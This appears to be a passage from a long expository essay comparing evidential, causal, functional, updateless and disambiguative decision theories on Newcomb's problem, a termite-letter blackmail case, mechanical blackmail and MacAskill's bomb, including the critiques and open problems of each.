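λ starts at 1 and b at 0. When the agent learns that an event happened, it deletes the outcomes in which the event didn't happen, but doesn't scale the remaining probabilities back up to 100%. It then adds the expected loss from the deleted outcomes to b. The full rule also rescales the results, which doesn't change how the policies rank.

For the owner with a letter, the deleted outcomes are those in which no letter came. Using the worst distribution for each policy, her figures are:

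| | Loss from outcomes with a letter | Amount carried forward in b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

The totals are the same as before the letter came, so she still refuses. Her refusal depends on the $10,000 in the top row, which is what a payer would lose, on average, from having termites and getting no letter. A follower of EDT holding a letter would leave this loss out, because she knows it hasn't happened to her. Updateless EDT also includes it, but requires a definite probability of termites.

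Aryal and colleagues built the first working learning program that follows these rules, for small problems where the situation stays the same from round to round. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, the program had lower worst-case regret (how far it fell short of the best policy) than standard learning programs. It also took one box in Newcomb's problem. When every set on its list has only one member, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian learner.

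### Letting contradictions identify the policy

The last table uses one distribution for payers and another for refusers, which assumes that the predictor's forecast matches the owner's policy. She could build this match into her model by including a copy of her reasoning inside the predictor, but no agent can contain a complete copy of itself.

Infra-Bayesianism avoids the need for a copy. The agent considers one hypothesis for each policy the predictor might expect. Under each hypothesis, if the agent ever acts against the forecast, it goes to "Nirvana", an imaginary state with infinite reward. The agent plans for the worst hypothesis, as if an opponent called Murphy had picked it. Murphy would never pick a hypothesis that might send the agent to Nirvana, so the agent only has to consider forecasts that its behaviour won't contradict. According to *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*,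 a large finite reward works less well, because it may not outweigh the other losses if the contradiction is very unlikely or far in the future.

Kosoy presented a simpler version in 2025 under the name disambiguative decision theory. It doesn't need infinite rewards, because a contradiction simply counts as no loss. The theory has three ingredients besides the list of policies:

- **L(ω)** is the loss in outcome ω. It can't be negative.
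- **K(π)** is the event that the agent's behaviour fits policy π. It contains every outcome in which the agent does nothing that π forbids.
- **Θ** is the agent's belief, a set of distributions over outcomes. In the general theory, the probabilities in a member of Θ may add up to less than 1, with the missing part standing for contradictions.

The agent chooses the policy π that makes this quantity smallest:

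max over θ in Θ of [ sum over ω in K(π) of θ(ω) × L(ω) ]

For each distribution in its belief, the agent adds up the expected loss from the outcomes that fit the policy, and it keeps the highest total. The name reflects that the belief Θ leaves open which policy the agent has, and restricting Θ to K(π) removes this ambiguity.

For the termite letter, Θ consists of two distributions and their mixtures. One describes what happens if the predictor expects payment, and the other what happens if it expects refusal:

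| Outcome | Fits which policy | Chance if predictor expects payment | Chance if predictor expects refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, she pays, no termites | Paying | 99% | 0% |
| Letter, she refuses, termites | Refusing | 0% | 1% |
| No letter, termites | Both | 1% | 0% |
| No letter, no termites | Both | 0% | 99% |

An outcome without a letter fits both policies, because the owner never has to answer. To evaluate paying, we leave out the second row:

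- Predictor expects payment: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Predictor expects refusal: 0.99 × $0 = $0

To evaluate refusing, we leave out the first row instead:

- Predictor expects payment: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000
- Predictor expects refusal: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

We can ignore the mixtures, since a mixture never has a higher total loss than both of the distributions it combines. The worst-case loss is $10,990 if the owner pays and $10,000 if the owner refuses, so the owner refuses.

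Kosoy considers FDT's answers correct but doubts that the theory is well defined, because nobody has explained how to assign logical counterfactuals in general. An owner who uses FDT has to know which distribution would follow from each output of her decision procedure. With this rule, she needs to know only the set of two distributions, because the rule matches them to policies by dropping contradictory pairings. She still has to get the two distributions from somewhere.

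Kosoy hopes that an agent could learn them. If a learning agent has this model on its list and does nearly as well as the model allows over many rounds, it must learn to refuse. Demski's agents learned to pay because they compared acts using only the rounds in which a letter came. This agent's losses are averaged over all rounds, including those in which a payer has termites and gets no letter.

### Formally causal and pseudocausal problems

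Kosoy uses two conditions to describe when the decision theories agree. Both compare the distributions that would result from different policies.

A problem is *formally causal* if, for any two policies, every outcome that fits both of them is equally likely under both. We would expect this if an agent's policy could affect the world only through its acts. The termite letter fails the test because two outcomes fit both paying and refusing but are not equally likely under both. Having termites and no letter has a 1% chance for a payer and no chance for a refuser. Having neither has no chance for a payer and a 99% chance for a refuser.

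The condition is only about probabilities, so a problem can be formally causal without having the causal structure that the name suggests. The ordinary Newcomb problem is formally causal because every outcome includes the agent's choice of boxes, so no outcome fits both policies and there is nothing to compare. EDT and FDT agree in formally causal problems, which is why both take one box. CDT can still disagree because it also needs a causal graph.

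A problem is *pseudocausal* if it meets a weaker condition. If everything that could happen to an agent with one policy is also consistent with a second policy, then both policies must lead to the same distribution over what happens. So what happens can't depend on how the agent would act in a situation that has no chance of arising.

The termite letter passes this test because each policy has a possible outcome that is inconsistent with the other. A payer gets a letter and pays 99% of the time, while a refuser gets one and refuses 1% of the time. The condition therefore rules nothing out.

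The second half of that argument depends on the chance of termites being above zero. If houses never had termites, a refuser would never get a letter. Everything that happened to her would also be consistent with a policy of paying, yet payers would get letters and lose $1,000. The problem would therefore no longer be pseudocausal. She should still refuse under the rule, because the most she could lose would be $0 by refusing and $1,000 by paying.

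Mechanical blackmail with a perfect predictor is similar. A refuser never receives a threat, so her experience is consistent with both policies, but payers do receive threats. The rule gives a worst-case loss of $1,000 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the victim refuses. The hypothesis that the predictor expects a refuser to pay is ruled out, because the threat would then arrive and her refusal would contradict the forecast. Kosoy therefore also defines a still weaker condition, which requires only that any policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with the best policy be equally good. Both of these blackmail problems satisfy it.

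### Stability under precommitment

Kosoy doubts that FDT is well defined and recognises that this makes it awkward to judge theories by how often they agree with FDT, so Kosoy also proposes a test that doesn't mention FDT. The test adds an earlier stage to the problem, in which the agent may bind itself to a policy. A theory is stable under precommitment if, by its own standards, remaining free is always at least as good as making the best available commitment.

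EDT passes in every formally causal problem. It fails with the termite letter because an owner who follows EDT would pay up to $990 beforehand to commit herself to refusing.

The carried-forward amounts in the table help explain the result. Once a letter arrives, EDT excludes the outcomes in which no letter comes. In a formally causal problem, those outcomes are equally likely and equally costly under both policies, so excluding them doesn't affect the ranking. Here they add $10,000 to a payer's expected cost and nothing to a refuser's. Without them, the expected cost is $990 for a payer and $10,000 for a refuser, so paying looks better. EDT then divides each figure by the chance of getting a letter, which is 99% for a payer and 1% for a refuser, and arrives at $1,000 and $1,000,000.

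An owner who follows disambiguative decision theory has no reason to bind herself. If she stays free and plans to refuse, her worst expected loss is $10,000, the same as if she had signed a contract.

CDT also passes in the letter problem but fails in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent that could act before the prediction would bind itself to take one box. Kosoy's first general account of CDT's stability was flawed, and Kosoy later replaced it with one based on causal graphs.

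### Problems that need repetition

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is harder for the new theory. Suppose the agent always takes both boxes if the million is missing, so its policies differ only in what it does when it sees the million. We can measure its losses as shortfalls from $1,001,000, the most it could get.

With a perfect predictor, an agent whose policy is to leave the $1,000 behind should get $1,000,000, a shortfall of $1,000. But the rule also covers the hypothesis that the predictor expects the agent to take both. The million is then missing, and the agent gets $1,000, a shortfall of $1,000,000. Nothing contradicts this hypothesis, because the agent never sees the million and so never shows what it would have done. The worst-case shortfall for taking both is also $1,000,000, so the rule ranks the two policies equally, while FDT recommends leaving the $1,000. Kosoy notes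 that in some variants the rule picks the worse policy.

The situation improves if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose that when it expects the agent to take both boxes, it still puts in the million 1% of the time. The hypothesis that it always expects this now has a 1% chance per round of running into a contradiction. In a single round, the two policies still tie at $990,000. Over many rounds, the worst average shortfalls separate:

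| Number of rounds | Leaves the $1,000 | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| 2 | $980,100 | $990,000 |
| 100 | About $366,000 | $990,000 |
| 1,000 | About $36,900 | $990,000 |

In 100 rounds, the hypothesis has only a 37% chance of surviving. In 1,000 rounds, the worst hypothesis is that the predictor misjudges the agent in about 99 of them. With enough rounds, the figure for leaving the $1,000 falls to $1,000, the amount expected under FDT.

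Kosoy proves that the rule and FDT agree in any problem that meets the weakest of the three conditions, if the problem is repeated enough times. They agree on the termite letter even without repetition.

Kosoy argues that these restrictions do little harm, because an agent needs repetition to learn anything and is never certain that it has understood its problem. If it sees something it thought impossible, it should conclude that it is facing a different problem. This seems a reasonable defence for a learning program, but it is less useful to someone who will see a pair of transparent boxes only once and wants to know what to do.

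### Adding the same loss to every outcome

Adding a fixed amount to every outcome makes no difference to an agent that follows EDT, CDT or FDT. But it can change the advice of disambiguative decision theory, because contradictions still count as no loss. In the single round with the 1% error rate, suppose the agent must also pay a tax of $1,000,000 whatever happens:

- Leaves the $1,000: 0.99 × ($1,000,000 + $1,000,000) = $1,980,000
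- Takes both: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + $1,000,000 = $1,990,000

An unavoidable tax breaks the tie, so the agent now leaves the $1,000. With the termite letter, a tax of any size adds the same amount to both worst cases, so the owner still refuses to pay.

Kosoy suspects that no learning agent can avoid this oddity, but hasn't yet shown why. Letting the fixed amount grow without limit gives an idealised version of the theory in which the amount no longer matters. This version is stable under precommitment in every pseudocausal problem. In the transparent-box case, if there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a contradiction, an agent using this version ignores the hypothesis that the predictor expects it to take both boxes, but if there is no chance, it takes the hypothesis fully seriously. An agent can't learn such a small difference from experience, which is why Kosoy thinks the idealised version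 is incompatible with learning.

### The cost of caution

A worst-case rule also makes an agent's choices depend heavily on what it admits into the set. Suppose the owner can't rule out that her letter comes from a vandal who writes to everyone and releases termites into the house of anyone who refuses. If she adds the vandal to her set without giving him a probability, refusing has a worst case of $1,000,000. Paying has a worst case of $11,000, which is the $1,000 payment plus an expected $10,000 from the usual 1% chance of termites. So she pays, however far-fetched the vandal is, and anyone else who could get a frightening enough story into her set could make her pay too.

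She can protect herself by treating the vandal and the predictor as two separate models and giving each a probability, as infra-Bayesianism allows. If w is the probability of the vandal, her expected losses are:

- Pay: w × $11,000 + (1 − w) × $10,990
- Refuse: w × $1,000,000 + (1 − w) × $10,000

She should then refuse if w is below about 0.1%. But the theory has no rule for which uncertainties should get a probability and which should go in the set, and here whether she pays depends on that choice.

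## What blackmail cases show about the choice of decision theory

EDT, CDT and FDT each give a different set of answers to Newcomb's problem, the termite letter and mechanical blackmail. The answers in the table are for a very accurate predictor and, in the blackmail cases, an agent who has already received the message.

| | Newcomb's problem | Termite letter | Mechanical blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
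| EDT | One box | Pay | Pay |
| CDT | Both boxes | Refuse | Pay |
| FDT | One box | Refuse | Refuse |
| Updateless EDT | One box | Refuse | Refuse |

We can compare the theories by their average results, calculated before any message arrives. EDT does worse than FDT by $990 with the termite letter and by $1,000 in mechanical blackmail. CDT does worse than FDT by $1,000 in mechanical blackmail and by $979,000 in Newcomb's problem. FDT and updateless EDT get the same results throughout, and Kosoy's disambiguative decision theory would too, so these problems give no reason to prefer one of the three to the others.

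### Two choices behind the verdicts

The verdicts depend on which kind of "if" an agent uses and on whether it chooses before or after taking account of what it has observed. MacDermott and colleagues separate the two with mechanised causal graphs. In such a graph, each ordinary variable has a partner, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind an act is the agent's decision rule. An accurate forecast depends on the rule, not on the act. Leaving out the other mechanisms, the graph for the termite letter is:

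- rule → act ← letter
- rule → forecast → letter ← termites

The loss depends on the act and the termites. Each theory corresponds to a different calculation on this graph:

- **EDT** conditions on the act and the letter. The letter is a collider, so conditioning on it makes the rule and the termites correlated. The act reveals the rule, and so it is evidence about termites.
- **CDT** sets the act, which cuts the arrow from the rule. The act then reveals nothing about the rule or the termites.
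- **FDT** sets the rule and leaves the letter out. Without conditioning on the collider, the chance of termites is 1% under either rule.
- **Updateless EDT** conditions on the rule and leaves the letter out. No arrow leads into the rule, so conditioning on it gives the same result as setting it.

In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer's forecast affects the agent's loss only by determining whether the program runs. EDT and CDT take as given that the program is running, so the forecast can no longer make a difference, and agents who follow either theory pay. An agent who chooses a rule without conditioning on the program running can still affect whether it runs.

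Combining the two choices gives six theories:

| Kind of "if" | Choose an act, given the observation | Choose a rule, leaving the observation out |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | EDT | Updateless EDT |
| Physical intervention | CDT | Updateless CDT |
| Logical intervention | Updateful FDT | FDT |

All three theories in the right-hand column recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and refusing in both blackmail cases, provided the predictor studies the agent after the agent's rule is in place. So these cases give a reason to choose before observing, but not yet a reason to adopt logical counterfactuals. Barnett defends a position of this kind in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, keeping CDT's physical causation but applying it to policies. Barnett argues that ignoring some observations becomes a virtue when an agent has to give others reliable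 assurances.

Another advantage of updateless CDT is that we can describe an experiment that would inform it. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the experiment would randomly assign decision rules instead of acts. If we did this with 20,000 homeowners before the predictor looked at them, about 1% of the houses in each group would have termites, and the group assigned the rule of paying would lose $990 more per homeowner on average. This avoids the flaw in the coin-tossing experiment because we would count every house, including those that got no letter.

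The kind of conditional an agent uses matters again when the predictor studies the agent before it can rewrite itself. In a case that MIRI calls retrocausal blackmail, a researcher copies an AI system's source code and considers releasing a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. The system can deactivate the virus only by paying $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The system may rewrite itself after the researcher copies the code but before the researcher decides. A CDT system can't change the existing copy by rewriting itself, so it stays as it is and pays. An FDT system refuses because it treats the forecast made from the copy as depending on its own output. Updateless EDT should also recommend refusing, since the system's rule is evidence about what the copy shows.

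The remaining cell in the table, updateful FDT, is harder to fill in. MacDermott and colleagues, who introduce the theory, say it takes both boxes when the boxes are transparent, and they expect it to disagree with EDT about the termite letter. But the result depends on the order of two steps. If the agent sets her output and then conditions on what she saw, she takes both boxes but also pays when she gets the letter. If she updates first and then works out what a different output would have changed, she refuses to pay but also leaves the $1,000 in its box. Neither order seems to give both verdicts they describe.

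### Whether being exploitable refutes a theory

The predictor with the termite letter can make money steadily from followers of EDT. The seller in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example can do the same with followers of CDT by offering two boxes for $1 each and putting $3 in each box she predicts the buyer won't take.

To see why a follower of CDT buys a box, let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy nothing, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted he would buy it, so it has money with probability p₀ + p₂. Likewise, box 2 has money with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one must be 50% or more. He treats that probability as unaffected by his choice, so he expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying that box. But if she is right 75% of the time, buyers lose $0.25 on average.

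Followers of EDT and FDT buy nothing. The scheme still works if the seller is right only 51% of the time instead of 75%, provided she puts in $2.02 instead of $3. A buyer who follows CDT then expects to gain at least one cent, but loses about one cent on average. Most people are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, by October 2020, had won 61% more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

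They make the average loss certain by having the seller offer, a day earlier, to cancel the sale for $0.20. We can build the same trap for EDT. Suppose that before any termite letter goes out, the predictor offers not to write to the owner for $500. She knows that she would pay if a letter came, which would cost her $990 on average, so she accepts. Whether or not she has termites, she is now $500 poorer than if she had declined the offer and ignored any letter. A follower of CDT would decline this offer but buy similar protection from the mechanical blackmailer, since she expects to pay $1,000 otherwise. Followers of FDT and updateless EDT would decline both offers.

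Losses like these are more troubling than the two-boxer's low winnings. The two-boxer can say that the million was never available to her, and she still gets $1,000, whereas the box buyer could have avoided any loss by not buying. Oesterheld and Conitzer add the practical concern that anyone able to predict a follower of CDT can profit by selling him boxes, while nobody has much to gain by setting up Newcomb's problem.

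Still, a defender can locate the supposed mistake more precisely. Paying $0.20 on Monday is sensible for anyone who knows he will buy a box on Tuesday, and Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a follower of EDT who knew this would also pay. So the fault, if there is one, lies in Tuesday's choice, which was right by CDT's standard. The termite trap has the same structure, and any fault there lies in the decision to pay once the letter arrives. The cases differ in one way that favours EDT. The buyer regrets his purchase as soon as he has paid, because he then agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, whereas the owner who has paid in response to the letter still thinks, by EDT's standard, that paying was better than refusing.

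Exploitability therefore doesn't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT, because each has its own trap. The traps do show that both theories can recommend paying to escape their own later advice. Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory should endorse its own use, and report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational. Isaacs and Levinstein would instead ask which theory's standard looks foolish. The traps are a strong reason to build updateless choice into an agent that strangers can study.

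### What makes a test fair

It is easy to invent a problem that makes any given theory look bad. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, which does well if a predictor rewards people for following it. In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares describes a predictor who gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows FDT. Another predictor could give the same sum to anyone who follows CDT, so neither case is a reason to prefer one theory to the other.

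Causal decision theorists have long said that Newcomb's problem is rigged in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem. Both blackmail cases are fair by this test. The mechanical blackmailer does not blackmail anyone who would refuse, including a follower of CDT who would refuse out of pride.

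The test isn't entirely neutral, though. "Behaviour" here has to include what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise, since a refuser escapes the threat because of how she would have answered it. Someone who thinks decision theory should judge only the choices people actually face could therefore reject the test. The philosopher William MacAskill also complains, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), that Yudkowsky and Soares neither define the class of fair problems exactly nor explain why success in that class should matter. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers that critics of fair problems wouldn't scrutinise any other way of making decisions this closely, which may be true but doesn't supply the missing definition.

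Oesterheld and Conitzer's requirement that the agent could have walked away without loss is easier to apply. A prize for belonging to a rival school fails it, because nobody loses money voluntarily. The termite letter meets it for the $1,000, though no choice protects the owner from the termites.

A dispute over one of Schwarz's examples shows how a problem can fail the fairness test. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable, and he knows that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If he follows FDT too, he has to consider that if he had no children, his father would have had none either. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, calls this unfair because it penalises the son for following FDT, whatever he decides. When Heighn's opponent answered that the son could do better by following CDT, Heighn replied that the son was choosing whether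 to have children, not which theory to follow. Heighn's charge of unfairness has some force, since the story links the father's choice to the son's only if the son follows FDT.

### A threat that no refuser could receive

A perfect predictor running the mechanical blackmail scheme threatens only people who will pay. If you receive her letter and refuse, she has predicted wrongly, which a perfect predictor can't do. This may seem to imply that you have to pay, or that the advice to refuse is about a situation that can't exist.

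In the MIRI exchange, Soares answers that the purpose of decisions is to make bad outcomes inconsistent. Every decision rules out the acts not chosen, and an agent that refuses threats also rules out the outcome in which a perfect predictor has threatened it. Similarly, a follower of CDT who takes the $100 in the cosmic-ray problem falsifies the claim that she takes it only when a ray has struck her brain.

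As with the termite letter, the predictor still has to imagine the contradictory situation to find out what you would do in it. In Soares's words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Levinstein compares this to backward induction in game theory, where players work out what they would do in positions that rational play never reaches.

On this view, someone holding the letter shouldn't assume it is real. She may exist only in the predictor's forecast, where refusing to pay keeps the real letter from being sent. Soares's correspondent objected that if you care only about your own life from now on, you should do whatever is best given what you have just learned. Soares replied that anyone able to make commitments should at least commit now to following FDT in every problem that begins in the future, and a follower of CDT can agree to that.

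Soares's answer works well for a perfect predictor, but a fallible one sometimes threatens people who refuse to pay, and they suffer real losses. To justify their refusal, a follower of FDT has to argue that an act is rational if it is part of a good policy.

### MacAskill's bomb

MacAskill's critique tests that claim with an extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100. The left box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated your choice and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right box. She left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion, you are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

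CDT and EDT advise taking the right box. FDT advises taking the left one, because if your decision procedure output "left", the simulation would almost certainly have gone left too and there would be no bomb. A policy of going left kills you once in 10²⁴ cases, while going right costs $100 every time. So FDT recommends the left box unless you would rather lose $10²⁶ than die.

MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what each act will bring you, you should choose the one that brings the most. Updateless EDT violates it too, since a policy of going left also has the better average. So his objection, like Schwarz's example of refusing to pay $1 to avoid ruin, is to updateless choice, and a better account of logical counterfactuals wouldn't remove it.

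In the main reply, Demski argues that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way of reliably getting agents into it, which he calls the construction. We should then judge a policy by its average result over everything the construction can produce, using the probabilities from before anyone observes anything. If we put a trillion trillion people who would go left through this construction, about one would die and the rest would pay nothing. The same number of people who would go right would each pay $100.

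MacAskill had already heard a version of this reply and objected that it ignores evidence. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. If you chose by your earlier expectations, you would order avocado. Demski answered that the policy that looks best in advance is to order whichever you turn out to like, so an updateless agent orders hummus. This answer works for the sandwich case because nobody's forecast of your order affects what you like. The bomb case is different because the forecast of what you would do on seeing the bomb helps determine whether it is there.

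A commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated chooser sees. If it sees an empty left box, it goes left, so a real person who sees a bomb there knows that the predictor has made a mistake. The best policy is then to go left when the box is empty and right when it contains a bomb, so even an updateless agent saves itself. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* fills this gap by stipulating that the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing the bomb, in which case FDT again recommends the left box.

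Guaranteed Payoffs also has a drawback. Suppose a predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 or lose $1, but she cannot make you pay. If you win, she pays you only if she predicted that you would have paid her after losing. Once you have lost, paying is certain to leave you $1 poorer, so it violates the principle. But someone who follows the principle can never collect, while someone who pays gains $0.50 per bet on average. Paying the $1 and choosing to burn to death both mean accepting a certain loss for the sake of a policy, though few people find paying the $1 as absurd.

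MacAskill proposes evaluating acts and dispositions separately, counting each as right if it has the best expected effects. He calls this global CDT. In mechanical blackmail, it implies that paying is the right act once the threat has arrived, but that a disposition to refuse is the right one to have. He also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of comparing unlike things, because CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right, whereas much of the case for FDT is about which method of deciding does best over a lifetime. The best method would also depend on the world. If followers of FDT were burned at the stake, for example, he would hope that his child followed a different theory.

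Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if you had. That inference fails under global CDT. The theory can fully explain why refusers do well, but it implies that a person who has successfully become a refuser makes a mistake when she refuses. The two sides still disagree about whether this result is intolerable or just an accurate description of her position.

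### What FDT still owes

Unlike updateless EDT, FDT has the separate problem of needing logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares supply the graph by hand in each example, and say that how to discover such graphs is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing it to be different means supposing something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider having the agent imagine using a different procedure instead, which is possible, but the blackmailer's forecast is about her actual procedure. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine every forecaster treating her actual procedure as though it behaved like the other one, which raises the original problem again. Yudkowsky and Soares are encouraged that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though the conjecture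 may turn out to be necessarily true.

MacAskill is less hopeful. The nearest world he can imagine where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 has laws of nature so different that it contains no atoms. He also doubts that there is a fact about which procedure a physical object is running. For example, a foreign calculator might show the same digits as an ordinary one, but with a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one has none. The two compute the same thing if the foreign minus sign means "positive", and different things if it doesn't.

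He raises a further problem about predictors who don't model anyone's reasoning. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor only checks nationality. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as mere correlation and recommends two-boxing. Likewise, if a blackmailer picks his victims by nationality, FDT's graph contains no arrow from the victim's output to the threat, so FDT recommends paying. That seems sensible, because refusing wouldn't have prevented the threat. But many forecasting methods fall between a nationality check and a full simulation, and FDT doesn't yet have a rule for which of them make the forecast depend on the victim's output.

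*Operationalizing FDT* (2026) tries to make the theory precise enough to use. It starts from the case of a hitchhiker dying in the desert, whom a driver will take to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. By the time he decides whether to pay, he has seen that she rescued him, and in FDT's graph the rescue is an effect of his own output. In an ordinary causal graph, the effects of an act come after the choice, so the agent can't have observed them when choosing. Under FDT, unlike CDT, the agent therefore has to forget any observations that depend on its output, such as the termite letter, before setting that output.

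The post suggests drawing an intuitive graph of which logical facts depend on which, then checking whether the facts are independent where the graph implies they should be. An agent who already knows the facts can't run this check, since certainty leaves no correlations to examine. The post proposes that such an agent could either go back to an earlier state of ignorance, perhaps by using a logical inductor's past probabilities, or count two facts as related if their shortest proofs share steps. A commenter objected that proving one fact never makes another harder to prove, so shared proofs may be unable to represent facts that count against each other.

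The proposal is still incomplete. The graph begins as a guess, and different graphs can fit the same correlations, as the punishment and selection graphs for the termite letter showed. The post replies that real graphs are rich enough for some further correlation to distinguish them, which is plausible but unproved. The proposal also has no settled way to forget a logical fact while remembering what depends on it.

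The agent must also never update its probabilities on observations. Otherwise it would count some evidence twice, once in its probabilities and once by crediting each decision to all its copies. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, it would then bet on tails at odds of 4 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The post admits that this rule creates an ugly boundary, because the agent may learn from a sum done in its head but not from a calculator's display.

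The post also gives no firm answer to a version of the termite letter without a predictor. Early in life, you find a proof that you will either burn $10 or die soon, but not both, and burning the money doesn't affect whether you die. If setting your output cuts the arrows leading into it, you keep the $10. If you forget what depends on your output but leave those arrows in place, you burn the money. The post tentatively favours cutting the arrows, but leaves open whether anyone could ever find such a proof.

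Another proposal from 2026 avoids the need to define logical counterfactuals. The agent first works out what CDT recommends, then looks for processes that match its own decision-making, using ordinary methods such as reading code, trying many inputs and checking a predictor's record. If it finds a likely match, it calculates what it would gain by choosing as if it controlled both processes, allowing for the chance that the match is false. It departs from CDT only if that gain is large enough. MacAskill's two calculators match under this approach, because relabelling the signs turns one calculator's answers into the other's.

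This is closer to how an engineer would treat the question, and it explains why a nationality check and a simulation call for different responses. But there is no general method for finding matches, and two agents with different skill at finding them will rightly act differently. A predictor who rewards an agent for choosing its second-best option can also defeat the procedure. Finding a match between itself and the mechanical blackmailer's forecast isn't enough to make an agent refuse, either. If the agent calculates the gain after accepting that her program is running, it will still pay, so even this version of FDT needs a rule for whether the agent should choose before or after it observes the threat.
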